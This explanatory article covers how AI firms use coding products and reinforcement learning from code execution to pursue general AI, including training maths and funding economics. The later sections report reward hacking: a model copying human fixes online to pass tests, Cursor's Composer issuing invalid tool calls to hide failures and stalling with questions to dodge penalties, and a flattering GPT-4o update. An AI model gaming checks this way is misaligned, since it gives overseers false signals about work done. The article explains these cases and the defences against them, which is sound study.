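# How AI developers use narrow commercial products to reach general AI

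## What it means to reach general AI through a narrow product

Poolside is an AI company that makes a programming assistant for large businesses. Its stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. In October 2024, its founders, Jason Warner and Eiso Kant, wrote in *Announcing our $500 million fundraise to make progress towards AGI* that they had dedicated themselves to AGI and that businesses with thousands of developers each were trying out the assistant. Kant told the World Economic Forum that Poolside had decided to approach AGI "by focusing first on models' capabilities to write code and build software".

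Under a domain-first strategy, a developer aims at general AI by first mastering and selling one kind of work, most often programming. Warner and Kant, among others, think an assistant that writes software leads to a machine that can do most intellectual work, though the two seem far apart.

### How developers make a model, and what counts as general

Poolside's assistant runs on a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, which also enables it to answer questions, summarise documents or write code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers make such models. In pretraining, they feed the model an enormous and varied collection of text, often with images and sound, for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This stage gives the model its breadth.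 The processing power used for pretraining, and later for running the finished model, is called compute. Post-training then shapes the model for particular uses. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

Transfer is a gain in one domain that comes from training in another. A model trained on one programming language that also improves at a second shows near transfer, because the tasks are alike. If the same training made it better at reading contracts, that would be far transfer. A company that wants to get from code to general AI needs a great deal of far transfer, or a substitute for it.

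How much a developer needs to reach general AI depends on what it means by the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a report for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Brian Merchant follows this definition through the company's later fundraising. Reflection AI, a start-up that began with programming, said in its launch post, *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025), that it aims to build a system that will do most cognitive work on a computer. Reflection calls this superintelligence, though it is close to what others mean by general AI. A coding system already does cognitive work on a computer, so a coding company that uses this definition starts fairly near its goal.

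*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines general AI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring this with the batteries of tests that psychologists use on people. A model could be the best programmer in the world and still fail, so a company that had built only a coding model would start far from general AI under this definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions based on human abilities, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. A coding company would then have to show how quickly its model learns tasks other than coding.

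### Five links from product to general capability

Between them, Poolside and Reflection make five claims about how one product brings general AI closer. They say that work on the product yields a training signal, brings in money and attracts researchers. They also say that the skill the model learns transfers to other work, and that the model speeds up AI research. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the other four are right.

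The argument about training signal starts from a shortage of data. Warner and Kant write that predicting text has brought models a long way, but models need orders of magnitude more data than people do, and for most skills that much data doesn't exist. Code offers a way around this shortage because a computer can run it to check whether it works. At the time of the announcement, Poolside's models were attempting millions of tasks across 130,000 real code bases and getting feedback from running every attempted solution. The argument holds only if code that runs successfully is good software and models keep improving with practice as the tasks get harder. It also requires the product to matter, and this part of the case is weaker than it first appears, because a company can run code against tests without any customers. Customers add knowledge of which tasks are worth practising, which is roughly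 Reflection AI's reason for designing research and product together.

Warner and Kant want a "powerful enough economic engine to fund the endeavor". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so Poolside's entire funding round would have paid for one such system and perhaps not much more. A narrow product can fund this work if its revenue, or investors' belief in its future revenue, keeps pace with the cost of compute after the company has paid to serve its customers.

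Researchers are scarce, and developers hope to attract and keep them with a product people use and the compute that its income buys. Warner and Kant describe Poolside as running two races at once, one for capability and one for customers, and they list talent among the advantages it needs in both. But an engineer who spends a month fitting the assistant into a bank's old systems is not training models that month, so the product has to attract more research time than it uses up.

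Reflection makes the boldest claim about transfer. Its launch post says that once a system can plan, write and refine complex software by itself, "similar capabilities seamlessly transfer to other computer-driven tasks". This could mean that the skill itself carries over, so that a model trained on code becomes better at, say, financial analysis with no further training. It could also mean that the method carries over, so that the company learns how to build tasks and graders for one kind of work and then does the same for the next. Reflection's plan to use its coding system as a "blueprint" suggests the second reading, and SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, likewise reported that the company expected to repurpose the technical building blocks of its programming tool. Expanding into new domains would cost much more if only the method carries over, because someone would have to find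 a usable score for each one, and few domains have a score as convenient as whether a program runs or crashes.

The claim about faster research applies to programming more than to other first products. AI researchers spend much of their time writing and running software, so a developer with a good coding agent (a model that reads, writes and runs software over many steps with little supervision) can use it for its own experiments. This helps little if researchers are mostly waiting for compute or do not know which experiment to run, because writing code is then not what slows the research. The company must also use the time it saves to make models more general, even though its customers would probably prefer a better programming tool.

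A company doesn't need all five. Money and researchers would help no matter what it sold, and a firm with a profitable payroll program could in principle spend the profits on general AI. Transfer makes programming more than a business choice. Without transfer or the boost to research, a coding company has some revenue but still has to build a general model, in competition with richer companies that already have one.

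### Three strategies, and how companies mix them

Reflection's launch post gives the domain-first strategy in two steps: build a superintelligent coding system, then expand to all other categories of computer-based work.

A general-first developer trains a broadly capable model, then builds products from it. OpenAI did this with the interface it opened to other companies in June 2020. Most AI systems of the time had a single use, but OpenAI (2020) offered "text in, text out" and left customers to find uses for it. A customer's software could send the model any English text and get back a continuation, and could often set it a new task with a few examples in the text.

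In the research-first strategy, a company puts research ahead of products or sells nothing until it has met its research goal. The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had nothing ready for the market and promised on its website "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Seventeen months later it had still released nothing but had secured access to a large computer, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

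These categories describe what a company does first, and few companies keep to one. Poolside is domain-first, but its founders write of language models trained on language as well as code, so its approach to programming already relies on something fairly general. Reflection has also moved toward more general models. Its investor Lightspeed now describes it as developing open-weight models, which anyone can download, for reasoning and agent tasks as well as coding. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. It started research-first, became general-first, and in 2021 produced Codex, a model for writing code that became the basis of the programming tool GitHub Copilot. Even Safe Superintelligence may not keep to its original approach. In August 2026, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported that the company had raised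 $7 billion and might be close to a product. Sutskever had already given two reasons for releasing something early: the research might take a long time, and the world might need to get used to such systems.

Companies mix the three strategies because all of them need a large pretrained model, and pretraining is so expensive that companies are under pressure to sell something once they have paid for it. The same model can also write code, answer questions and draft letters, so it is cheap to try a second market.

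### A narrow product on a general model

"Narrow" can describe a product or the model it runs on, and much of the disagreement about the domain-first strategy comes from confusing the two.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion at Go in 2016, was a narrow model that could only play Go, whatever software was built around it. A customer-service chatbot that discusses only deliveries and refunds may instead run on another company's general model, an arrangement that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In that case, the chatbot's limits come from the instructions and software around the model. The report distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Some cases fall in between, such as a general model that a developer has trained further on a large collection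 of radiological images. Poolside's models also belong in this group, but they specialize in code.

Reflection's founders say that members of their team built narrow game-playing systems, including AlphaGo, from 2013 to 2020, then broader language models such as PaLM and Gemini over the next four years. They plan to combine the two approaches, using language models for breadth and reinforcement learning to raise skill above the human level.

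AlphaGo had no general pretraining to build on, so its inability to do other work, such as accounting, is not evidence against Poolside's approach. When a company with a successful coding tool goes on to sell an office assistant, that is only weak evidence that practice on code improves other skills, because the model may have learned its office skills earlier, in pretraining. To find out, someone has to train the same model with and without the practice on code and compare the two on other work.

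### From a laboratory with nothing to sell to the code-first start-ups

Researchers hoped that solving one task would lead to general AI long before language models existed. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) recalled that early researchers had expected chess to lead them to human-level intelligence, but that the solution turned out to be a search through a huge number of moves, which was of little use for anything else. OpenAI itself started without choosing a task or a product. It was a non-profit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of its $1 billion in pledges over the next few years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that at the start "we did not contemplate products, a business model" (OpenAI, 2025).

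The expected cost of computing changed that. Merchant quotes OpenAI's recollection that in early 2017 its leaders estimated that the computing AGI might need would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise.

Venture investors in 2018 did not expect to fund general AI (AGI). Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reports on a panel of them at a conference in Prague that August. They wanted their money back, with a profit, in five to ten years, and AGI was too far off for that. Start-ups therefore worked on very specific problems. The article said that optimising a system for one task would never produce AGI, so governments would have to fund it. Some panellists added that governments might do best to give the money to private managers such as themselves, a suggestion the reporter advised readers to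 treat with scepticism.

Within a year, OpenAI found a way to raise private money. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. OpenAI (2019) still said that it would focus on new technology, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. Altman told an audience that spring that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue", and that the plan was to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion. Announcing the deal, OpenAI (2019) conceded that the obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it would license technology to Microsoft instead. Vanian (2019) reported that by October Altman was saying OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit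 had ever raised.

OpenAI released the interface in June 2020, less than eleven months after the Microsoft deal. OpenAI (2020) later called it the company's first commercial product. By then the company had reversed its view of products. Selling access brought in revenue, and OpenAI now wrote that it had also sharpened the company's focus on general-purpose AI. This is the company's account of its own decision, but it is plausible for this product, because a general interface needs a general model. A tool for one trade might well have pulled the research towards that trade.

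Merchant sees OpenAI's talk of AGI in these years as marketing. In his timeline, the term tends to appear when the company needs investors or wants to remind the press of its mission, and he argues that the promise of AGI stood in for a business model. He has a point about the timing, since AGI was in the headline of the Microsoft announcement. But OpenAI had this aim before it sought capital. Its 2015 announcement already described machines reaching human performance on virtually every intellectual task. A goal can be sincere and also help raise money, and Merchant accepts that many of the people involved believe what they say about the dangers of AI.

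The code-first companies came next. Eric Steinberger and Sebastian De Ro founded Magic in 2022 to build an AI software engineer, and Maginative's *Magic AI Secures $117 Million to Build an AI Software Engineer* reported that they had raised over $145 million in total. Magic saw that engineer as a milestone on the way to AGI, according to Freethink's *AI startup Magic is building a "superhuman software engineer"*. Warner and Kant started Poolside in 2023, according to its partner AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Reflection published its two-step plan in March 2025. Investors had also come to accept the approach. The venture firm Sequoia Capital featured Steinberger in a podcast episode titled *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*.

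The Prague panel was wrong about funding, since private investors paid for work on general AI long before it existed. The technical half of the old view has held up better. The newer start-ups, Poolside and Reflection, do not contradict it, because they never proposed to reach AGI with a narrow algorithm. They start with language models that are already broad, and they are betting that code is an unusually good domain for training them further.

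## Why software is the usual first domain and how it trains a model

Poolside, Reflection and Magic all start with programming, but each gives a different reason for expecting it to lead to general AI.

Poolside's founders, Warner and Kant, treat programming as a large sample of human thinking. Their *Poolside's journey to AGI* calls mastering software development the fastest path to AGI. By this they mean handling long projects with many dependent steps, which they think requires a model of the world, planning and weighing alternatives. They plan to start by helping developers write software, then let anyone build software by directing an AI that does most of the work, and finally extend the same abilities to all other fields. In a 2025 talk written up by Air Street Press, an investor's publication, Kant said, "You can't separate reasoning capabilities from general intelligence."

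In a later company post, also titled *Poolside's journey to AGI*, Wang, Zinov and colleagues still call software engineering "a proxy for general intelligence", but they now credit human language with unlocking generalisation and reasoning, and see code mainly as a source of practice. They borrow a description of web text as the fossil fuel of AI, a stock that will run out, and compare the data a model generates by acting and seeing the results to renewable energy. Their claim about code is more modest than Warner and Kant's and easier to defend, because it requires only that programming keep a model supplied with useful exercises, not that it contain most of what makes up intelligence.

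Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, calls his company's work "the root node problem of our lifetime" in Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Reflection*. Every branch of a tree diagram descends from the root node, which AIM Research's *Google DeepMind Veterans Raise $130M to Build AI That Codes Without Humans* identifies here as autonomous coding. Laskin argues that a screen and a mouse suit people because they evolved to handle objects in space, while code suits language models because they learned from text. According to Summify's *Solve coding, solve AGI*, a machine-written summary of an interview with him, code is "ergonomic" for language models, and teaching them to use graphical interfaces would take a lot of noisy data.

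SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, has a much broader product but has come to a similar view. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that Grok's office and design work depends on its coding, because an agent that reads, writes and runs code can operate any digital tool or file. The argument is that coding gives the model a means of doing other work, and it doesn't require coding to improve the model's judgment about that work. For example, the model can write a script that opens and searches a thousand contracts, though it still has to know what to look for.

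Magic's founder, Eric Steinberger, expected an automated software engineer to build everything else. He told Sequoia Capital's podcast that such an engineer is "like the MVP of AGI", using the start-up term for a minimum viable product, the simplest version worth releasing. He reasoned that a great software engineer should be able to do every job at Magic, including making the next model. He admired OpenAI's video generator, Sora, but saw no point in training anything like it if models could soon code themselves.

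The three companies rely on different assumptions. Poolside assumes that practice on code improves a model's thinking about other subjects, which experiments can test. Magic's plan doesn't require this, because a model that was good only at AI engineering would be enough if that engineering is what limits AI research. Reflection's argument about interfaces applies only to work that a program can reach, which excludes much of what people do at a desk, such as persuading a colleague.

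### What a first domain needs

The arguments for starting with code rest on four properties: a program can easily check the work, the tasks vary widely, the work requires no physical action, and customers pay for it. Go, the game that AlphaGo mastered, has two of these. A program can determine who won, and games can be played without a physical board, but Go is a single game and offers little to sell.

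A program can check a model's code faster than any human reviewer could. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that three small models learning to fix software took an average of 250 to 280 seconds per attempt, and that checking each attempt to compute the reward took about 15 or 16 seconds. However, a program can check only some of what makes software good. SpaceXAI concedes in its model card that correctness alone is an insufficient measure of usefulness, and lists style, test coverage and sticking to the scope of the request as things that also matter to a project's maintainers.

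Wang and colleagues argue for variety. Poolside draws its practice tasks from open-source projects in Python, Rust, Java, Go and other languages, and its models debug, restructure and extend these programs. Open-source projects are convenient because anyone may copy them and many come with tests, but they are a biased sample. TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on Asimov* (2025) reports that Laskin's target customers have very large private code bases, and that he complains existing coding agents have "amnesia", losing track of the code between sessions. Working on a small public library gives a model little practice at keeping track of a large code base from one session to the next.

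Because software work has no physical steps, an AI developer can run many attempts at once, discard the failures, and give the model realistic practice. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind the AI code editor Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer. They think code suits reinforcement learning so well partly because its working environment is much easier to simulate faithfully than a robot's. A compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) behaves the same way in training as on a customer's computer.

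*SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, puts Cursor's annualised revenue near $2.6 billion in June 2026. Steinberger thought that programming was unusual because its market was large enough for investors to pay for a start-up's own models. He said that nobody would fund an email assistant any more. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the founders chose programming for its market and adopted their theory of intelligence afterwards. Their statements cannot settle this, because a company would begin by selling a programming tool whether it believed the theory or only wanted the revenue.

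### How a model learns from running code

Poolside calls its method reinforcement learning from code execution feedback. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical setup for software engineering, using two open-source coding agents as examples.

The trainers take a real project and an issue, a written report of a bug or a missing feature. They put the project's whole repository (its files and their history) into a container, a sealed workspace with its own tools and tests, so that every attempt begins from the same state and can't damage anything outside. The model reads the issue, then searches for the relevant function, opens files, edits lines, runs commands and reads the error messages. A typical attempt takes 15 to 50 such actions. When the model submits its change, the grader runs the tests for that issue. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

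The model tries each issue 8 to 16 times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, runs each attempt in a fresh sandbox and records every fragment of text the model produced, along with the probability the model gave it. Training requires these probabilities because it works by raising some of them and lowering others.

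How far to raise or lower them depends on the rest of the group. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) sets out the formula:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

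Suppose a model attempts to fix a bug eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. A pass has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failure has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The training software makes the actions in the two passing attempts more likely, each weighted by 1.73, and the actions in the six failures less likely, each weighted by 0.58. The advantages sum to zero across the group, so training reinforces an attempt only if it scores above the average of the model's attempts at the same bug.

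| Passes out of eight | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no passes | nothing to learn |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | nothing to learn | no failures |

A rare success or failure changes the model more than a common one. The method is crude in that the tests check only the final result, so if a passing attempt includes ten useful actions and five pointless ones, all fifteen are reinforced equally. Pointless actions become less common only over many attempts, because they also appear in failures.

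Not all developers use GRPO. According to LabIndex, a site that catalogues models, Poolside compared it with two alternatives when training its Laguna M.1 model and chose one of them, CISPO. The reward still came from software tasks that a program could check.

In the top and bottom rows of the table, every attempt has the same reward. The distance from the mean and the standard deviation are therefore both zero, and the advantage is zero or undefined, as *DSPO* (2025) notes. The model learns nothing from the computer time used on those attempts. *DAPO* (2025) shows that this gets worse as training succeeds, because the model solves more of its tasks on every attempt, leaving fewer that contribute to each update. It addresses this by sampling more tasks than the update needs and discarding any with a success rate of 0 or 1.

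*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many attempts the remedy takes. If the model solves a task with probability p, the expected number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1. That is 3 attempts for a task the model solves half the time, a little over 4 for one it solves a quarter of the time, and about 100 for one it solves either 1 or 99 per cent of the time. With a fixed group of eight attempts, a task the model solves 1 per cent of the time yields eight failures about 92 per cent of the time.

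A developer therefore needs tasks that the model can sometimes do, and harder ones as it improves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends starting with issues that a project's maintainers have marked as suitable for newcomers and working up to changes that span many files. Programming has plenty of both easy and hard tasks, an advantage that people often overlook when they focus on how easy code is to check.

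Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that succeeds, so it can't improve a model that never does. Developers therefore usually begin by training the model to imitate examples of sensible behaviour. Laskin compares this to AlphaGo, which imitated human games before it played against itself. Chowdhery, one of his researchers, describes the challenge in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Coding* (2025) as turning occasional correct answers into reliable behaviour across a whole engineering workflow.

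Practice at fixing software makes a model better at fixing software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, to 55 per cent, from 30 per cent with training on examples alone. LabIndex lists 74.6 per cent for Laguna M.1 in 2026. Both figures measure the skill the models practised, so they don't show whether it carries over to anything else.

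### When the tests pass and the work isn't done

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, and passing the tests is only a stand-in for fixing the bug. This caused trouble with Laguna S 2.1, a model Poolside released in July 2026. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that during training the model gamed more than half of its SWE-bench tasks by looking up the human developers' fixes online instead of solving the problems itself. A small change to the prompt brought the rate below 2 per cent.

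The remedy was encouragingly small, but Poolside first had to notice the cheating, which it could not have done from the score alone. A model gets a reward of 1 whether it copies the answer or works it out. Poolside now publishes a full record of every attempt in its final evaluations, and says it has been working on adversarial judging, in which a judge looks for cheating.

*LEGO-RL* builds its defences into the workspace. A separate program that the agent cannot modify controls network access. The system hides the repository's history while the agent works, because it may contain the real fix, and restores it when grading requires it. The system also packs everything the tests depend on into the container, so that nothing outside it can change the result.

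Federico Cassano, who works on Composer at Cursor, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that training environments have to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, because a model can sometimes detect a fake one. It may then learn tricks that earn reward there and behave differently in real use. Another guest, Dmytro Dzhulgakov, said that "models love to cheat" and that reinforcement learning is very good at encouraging it.

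The fifteen seconds in *SWE-MiniSandbox* cover only running a check, and making the check trustworthy takes much more work. Code still has an advantage over most other kinds of work, because an engineer can at least seal the workspace and read the record afterwards. Anyone repeating the method in another domain will have to build the defences as well as the grader.

### What customers add

Since none of this training needs a customer, a product improves the model directly only if its users provide information that tests can't. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues think users do provide it. In their experience, the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that person decides whether the agent understood the request, changed too much or should have asked first.

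Cursor's best-documented example is Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. To reduce bad suggestions, Cursor trained Tab itself instead of adding a separate filter, with a reward based on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions.

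In Cursor's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. A model that maximises the reward will therefore show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Developers can move this threshold by changing the reward values. The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

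The update is mathematically valid only for suggestions made by the current version of the model. Each time the weights change, Cursor therefore has to send the new version to users and collect their reactions to it, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A company without many active users could not do this.

The resulting Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative to the previous model, and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, Tab mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. This helps programmers by interrupting them less often, but it is only modest evidence that customers' clicks make a model more intelligent.

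Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, its agent. The company turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions into reward signals, updates the model, tests it for regressions and can release a new version about every five hours. Compared with the previous model, the agent's edits stayed in the code base 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are small for so much data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will be judging finished work. They also want to tailor Composer to particular organisations. That makes sense as a product, but it fits the model to one customer's habits, and a company aiming at general AI needs a model that works more broadly.

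Customers can help improve a model without giving it a reward. Cognition, which makes coding agents, found that its model lacked efficient tools for looking up where code defines and uses a function. It built the tools, added them to its product and its training environments, and trained the model again. Wang and colleagues have a larger plan in which, over time, many agents in live use would send back compile logs, test results, execution records and performance measurements. Cursor's figures are a better guide to what live use has achieved so far.

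### Why customers' approval can mislead

Accepted suggestions are easy to count, but they are not always good. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot coding assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate. It says in *The road to better completions* that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to optimise also for how many characters users accepted and then kept, and its new model did 20 per cent better on that measure.

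Rejections are also hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of the Tab method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. A suggestion can therefore count as rejected when the programmer was still reading it carefully or had stepped away.

Models exploit gaps in live rewards too. Cursor at first threw out any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a garbled command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept the failures out of the training data, so Cursor began counting those requests as failures. Composer later learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward for edits after its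 monitoring showed the editing rate falling.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because people who are trying to get something done will object, so each cheat in effect produces a bug report. This is persuasive for broken code but much less so for faults that people enjoy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering. ZenML's summary of a discussion among Cursor's team links that episode to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the team distrusted because they come only from people who bother to rate and may not show whether the task succeeded. Programming offers some protection, because a flattering explanation won't make a failing test pass, but that protection shrinks as a company relies more on approval instead of tests.

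### Who lets a developer learn from their work

GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on interactions with the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of Copilot unless users opted out. The data it may collect includes accepted and modified suggestions, the code around the cursor, file names and how a user moves through a project. GitHub excludes data from the Business and Enterprise versions.

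Large companies often guard their code, and suppliers that want their business have to accept this. That is a particular problem for Poolside and Reflection. Laskin thinks the credible route to superintelligence is practice on real business workflows, yet TBPN Digest reports that his company, Reflection, sells to large businesses and keeps their data on the customers' own infrastructure. Poolside says it deploys into the development environments of government, defence and other highly regulated organisations. Such customers seem among the least likely to send back the production logs that Wang and colleagues are counting on. They can still tell a supplier what went wrong, which helps it choose tasks but doesn't give it a stream of training data.

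Products for individual programmers bring smaller contracts but give the developer much more data to learn from. The technology site tbreak reported that SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.6 additional training on anonymised data from Cursor's users, and that its parent, SpaceX, completed the purchase of Cursor's maker in the same month. A company as large as Microsoft also has enough programmers to use data from its own staff, unlike a start-up with a few dozen engineers. Before GitHub began training on the public's interactions, it found that data from Microsoft employees improved acceptance rates in several programming languages.

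### Mathematics, robots and computer screens

Other companies have made different bets, and the properties that favour code explain much of what they gain and lose.

Mathematics is easier to verify than software. Harmonic trains models to write proofs in a formal language, in which a computer checks every step. A program can pass all its tests and still contain a bug that nobody thought to test for, whereas a proof that passes the checker is correct for the statement it proves. The work also needs no physical steps, and a model can fail millions of times with no expense beyond the computing. But it is hard to find enough people who will pay for proofs. Laskin prefers business workflows to olympiad problems for his own training, and Steinberger gave up mathematics for AI as a teenager because he wanted to be useful. Neither objection is about whether practice at proofs improves reasoning in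 general. If it does, mathematics could be a better training domain than software even if it makes less money.

Robotics has the reverse problem. Physical Intelligence trains general models to control robots, and a robot that could do any physical job would have an enormous market. But each attempt happens in real time, objects break, and somebody has to put the shirt back before the robot can try folding it again. Simulation helps less than it does in programming, because cloth and friction are harder to reproduce than a compiler. Judging the result may take a camera and another model, which can itself be wrong. Wang and colleagues argue for leaving such work until later. They predict that a system that already reasons well in language will need much less data to learn vision or movement, since it would mostly be translating plans into another form, but this has not been confirmed.

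Computer use is the domain most similar to code. Adept originally set out to build a model that would operate ordinary software through the screen, as an office worker does. This covers more kinds of work than programming but still happens entirely on computers. Developers can check an agent's work where they can build a copy of the software. *EntWorld* (2026) packs the code and databases of business websites into containers and trains agents there, first by imitation and then with GRPO, using a rule-based reward, much as developers train models on code. Building these environments is the expensive part, because someone has to write the rules that decide whether an agent approved an invoice, whereas an open-source project often comes with its own tests.

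Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, from 2024, describes Reflection's plan to start with web browsing, coding and computer operating systems together and expand from there. By its launch in March 2025, the company had narrowed the start to coding alone.

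## How revenue and investor expectations pay for general models

Whatever domain a company starts with, it has to pay for a model before the model brings in any revenue, and the next model usually costs more. A product can therefore be profitable but not earn enough to fund the company's next step towards general AI.

Suppose a model costs C to train. After the company has paid for the computers that serve its customers, the model earns m times C. Its successor costs g times C. The company has mC and needs gC, so outside investors must supply the difference:

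funding gap = (g − m) × C

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and earns $200 million after serving costs. It is a commercial success, but if its successor costs ten times as much to train, or $1 billion, the company still needs another $800 million. If each model keeps earning twice its training cost and each successor keeps costing ten times as much, the gap grows to $8 billion for the next model and $80 billion for the one after that.

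| Case (C = $100 million) | m | g | Profit on the model | Investors must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to sell | 0 | 10 | −$100 million | $1 billion |
| The example above | 2 | 10 | $100 million | $800 million |
| Higher earnings | 3 | 10 | $200 million | $700 million |
| Slower growth in costs | 2 | 3 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Both | 3 | 3 | $200 million | nothing |

In the example, a successful product reduces the amount the company needs from investors by only a fifth, from $1 billion to $800 million. At this stage, the product helps the company more by attracting that investment.

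Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes his industry in much the same way. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how AI laboratories would ever make a profit. Amodei, stressing that his numbers were only illustrative, imagined a model that costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, while the company spends $10 billion on the next model. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. Here C is $1 billion, m is 3 and g is 10, so the gap is $7 billion.

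Investors get their money back only if g eventually falls below m. Amodei thinks it will, because the industry's compute is roughly tripling each year and no economy can grow that fast for long. He expects three or four companies to remain, as in cloud computing, because the cost of entry will keep out rivals that would push profits to zero. Patel objected that a laboratory can charge high prices only while its model is better than the alternatives, so it must keep paying to develop successors. Amodei replied that models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He conceded that this protection might disappear if AI could build AI models by itself.

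A company can't simply choose a lower g, because its rivals may keep spending. Some of them, such as Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, can also cover their funding gaps with large profits from other businesses. Fortune reported that for 2026 Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta as much as $135 billion.

### Ordering compute before the customers arrive

The formula leaves out timing. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so a company must decide how much compute to buy before it knows how much it will sell.

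Amodei gave Patel the example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If demand falls short, the company uses the idle computers for research and gets stronger models but less profit. At the same ratio of revenue to compute, sales of $90 billion would use $30 billion of compute, leaving $70 billion for research and a loss of $10 billion. If demand is higher than expected, serving customers takes compute away from research and profit rises. Amodei therefore sees profit in this industry largely as a sign that a company underestimated its demand.

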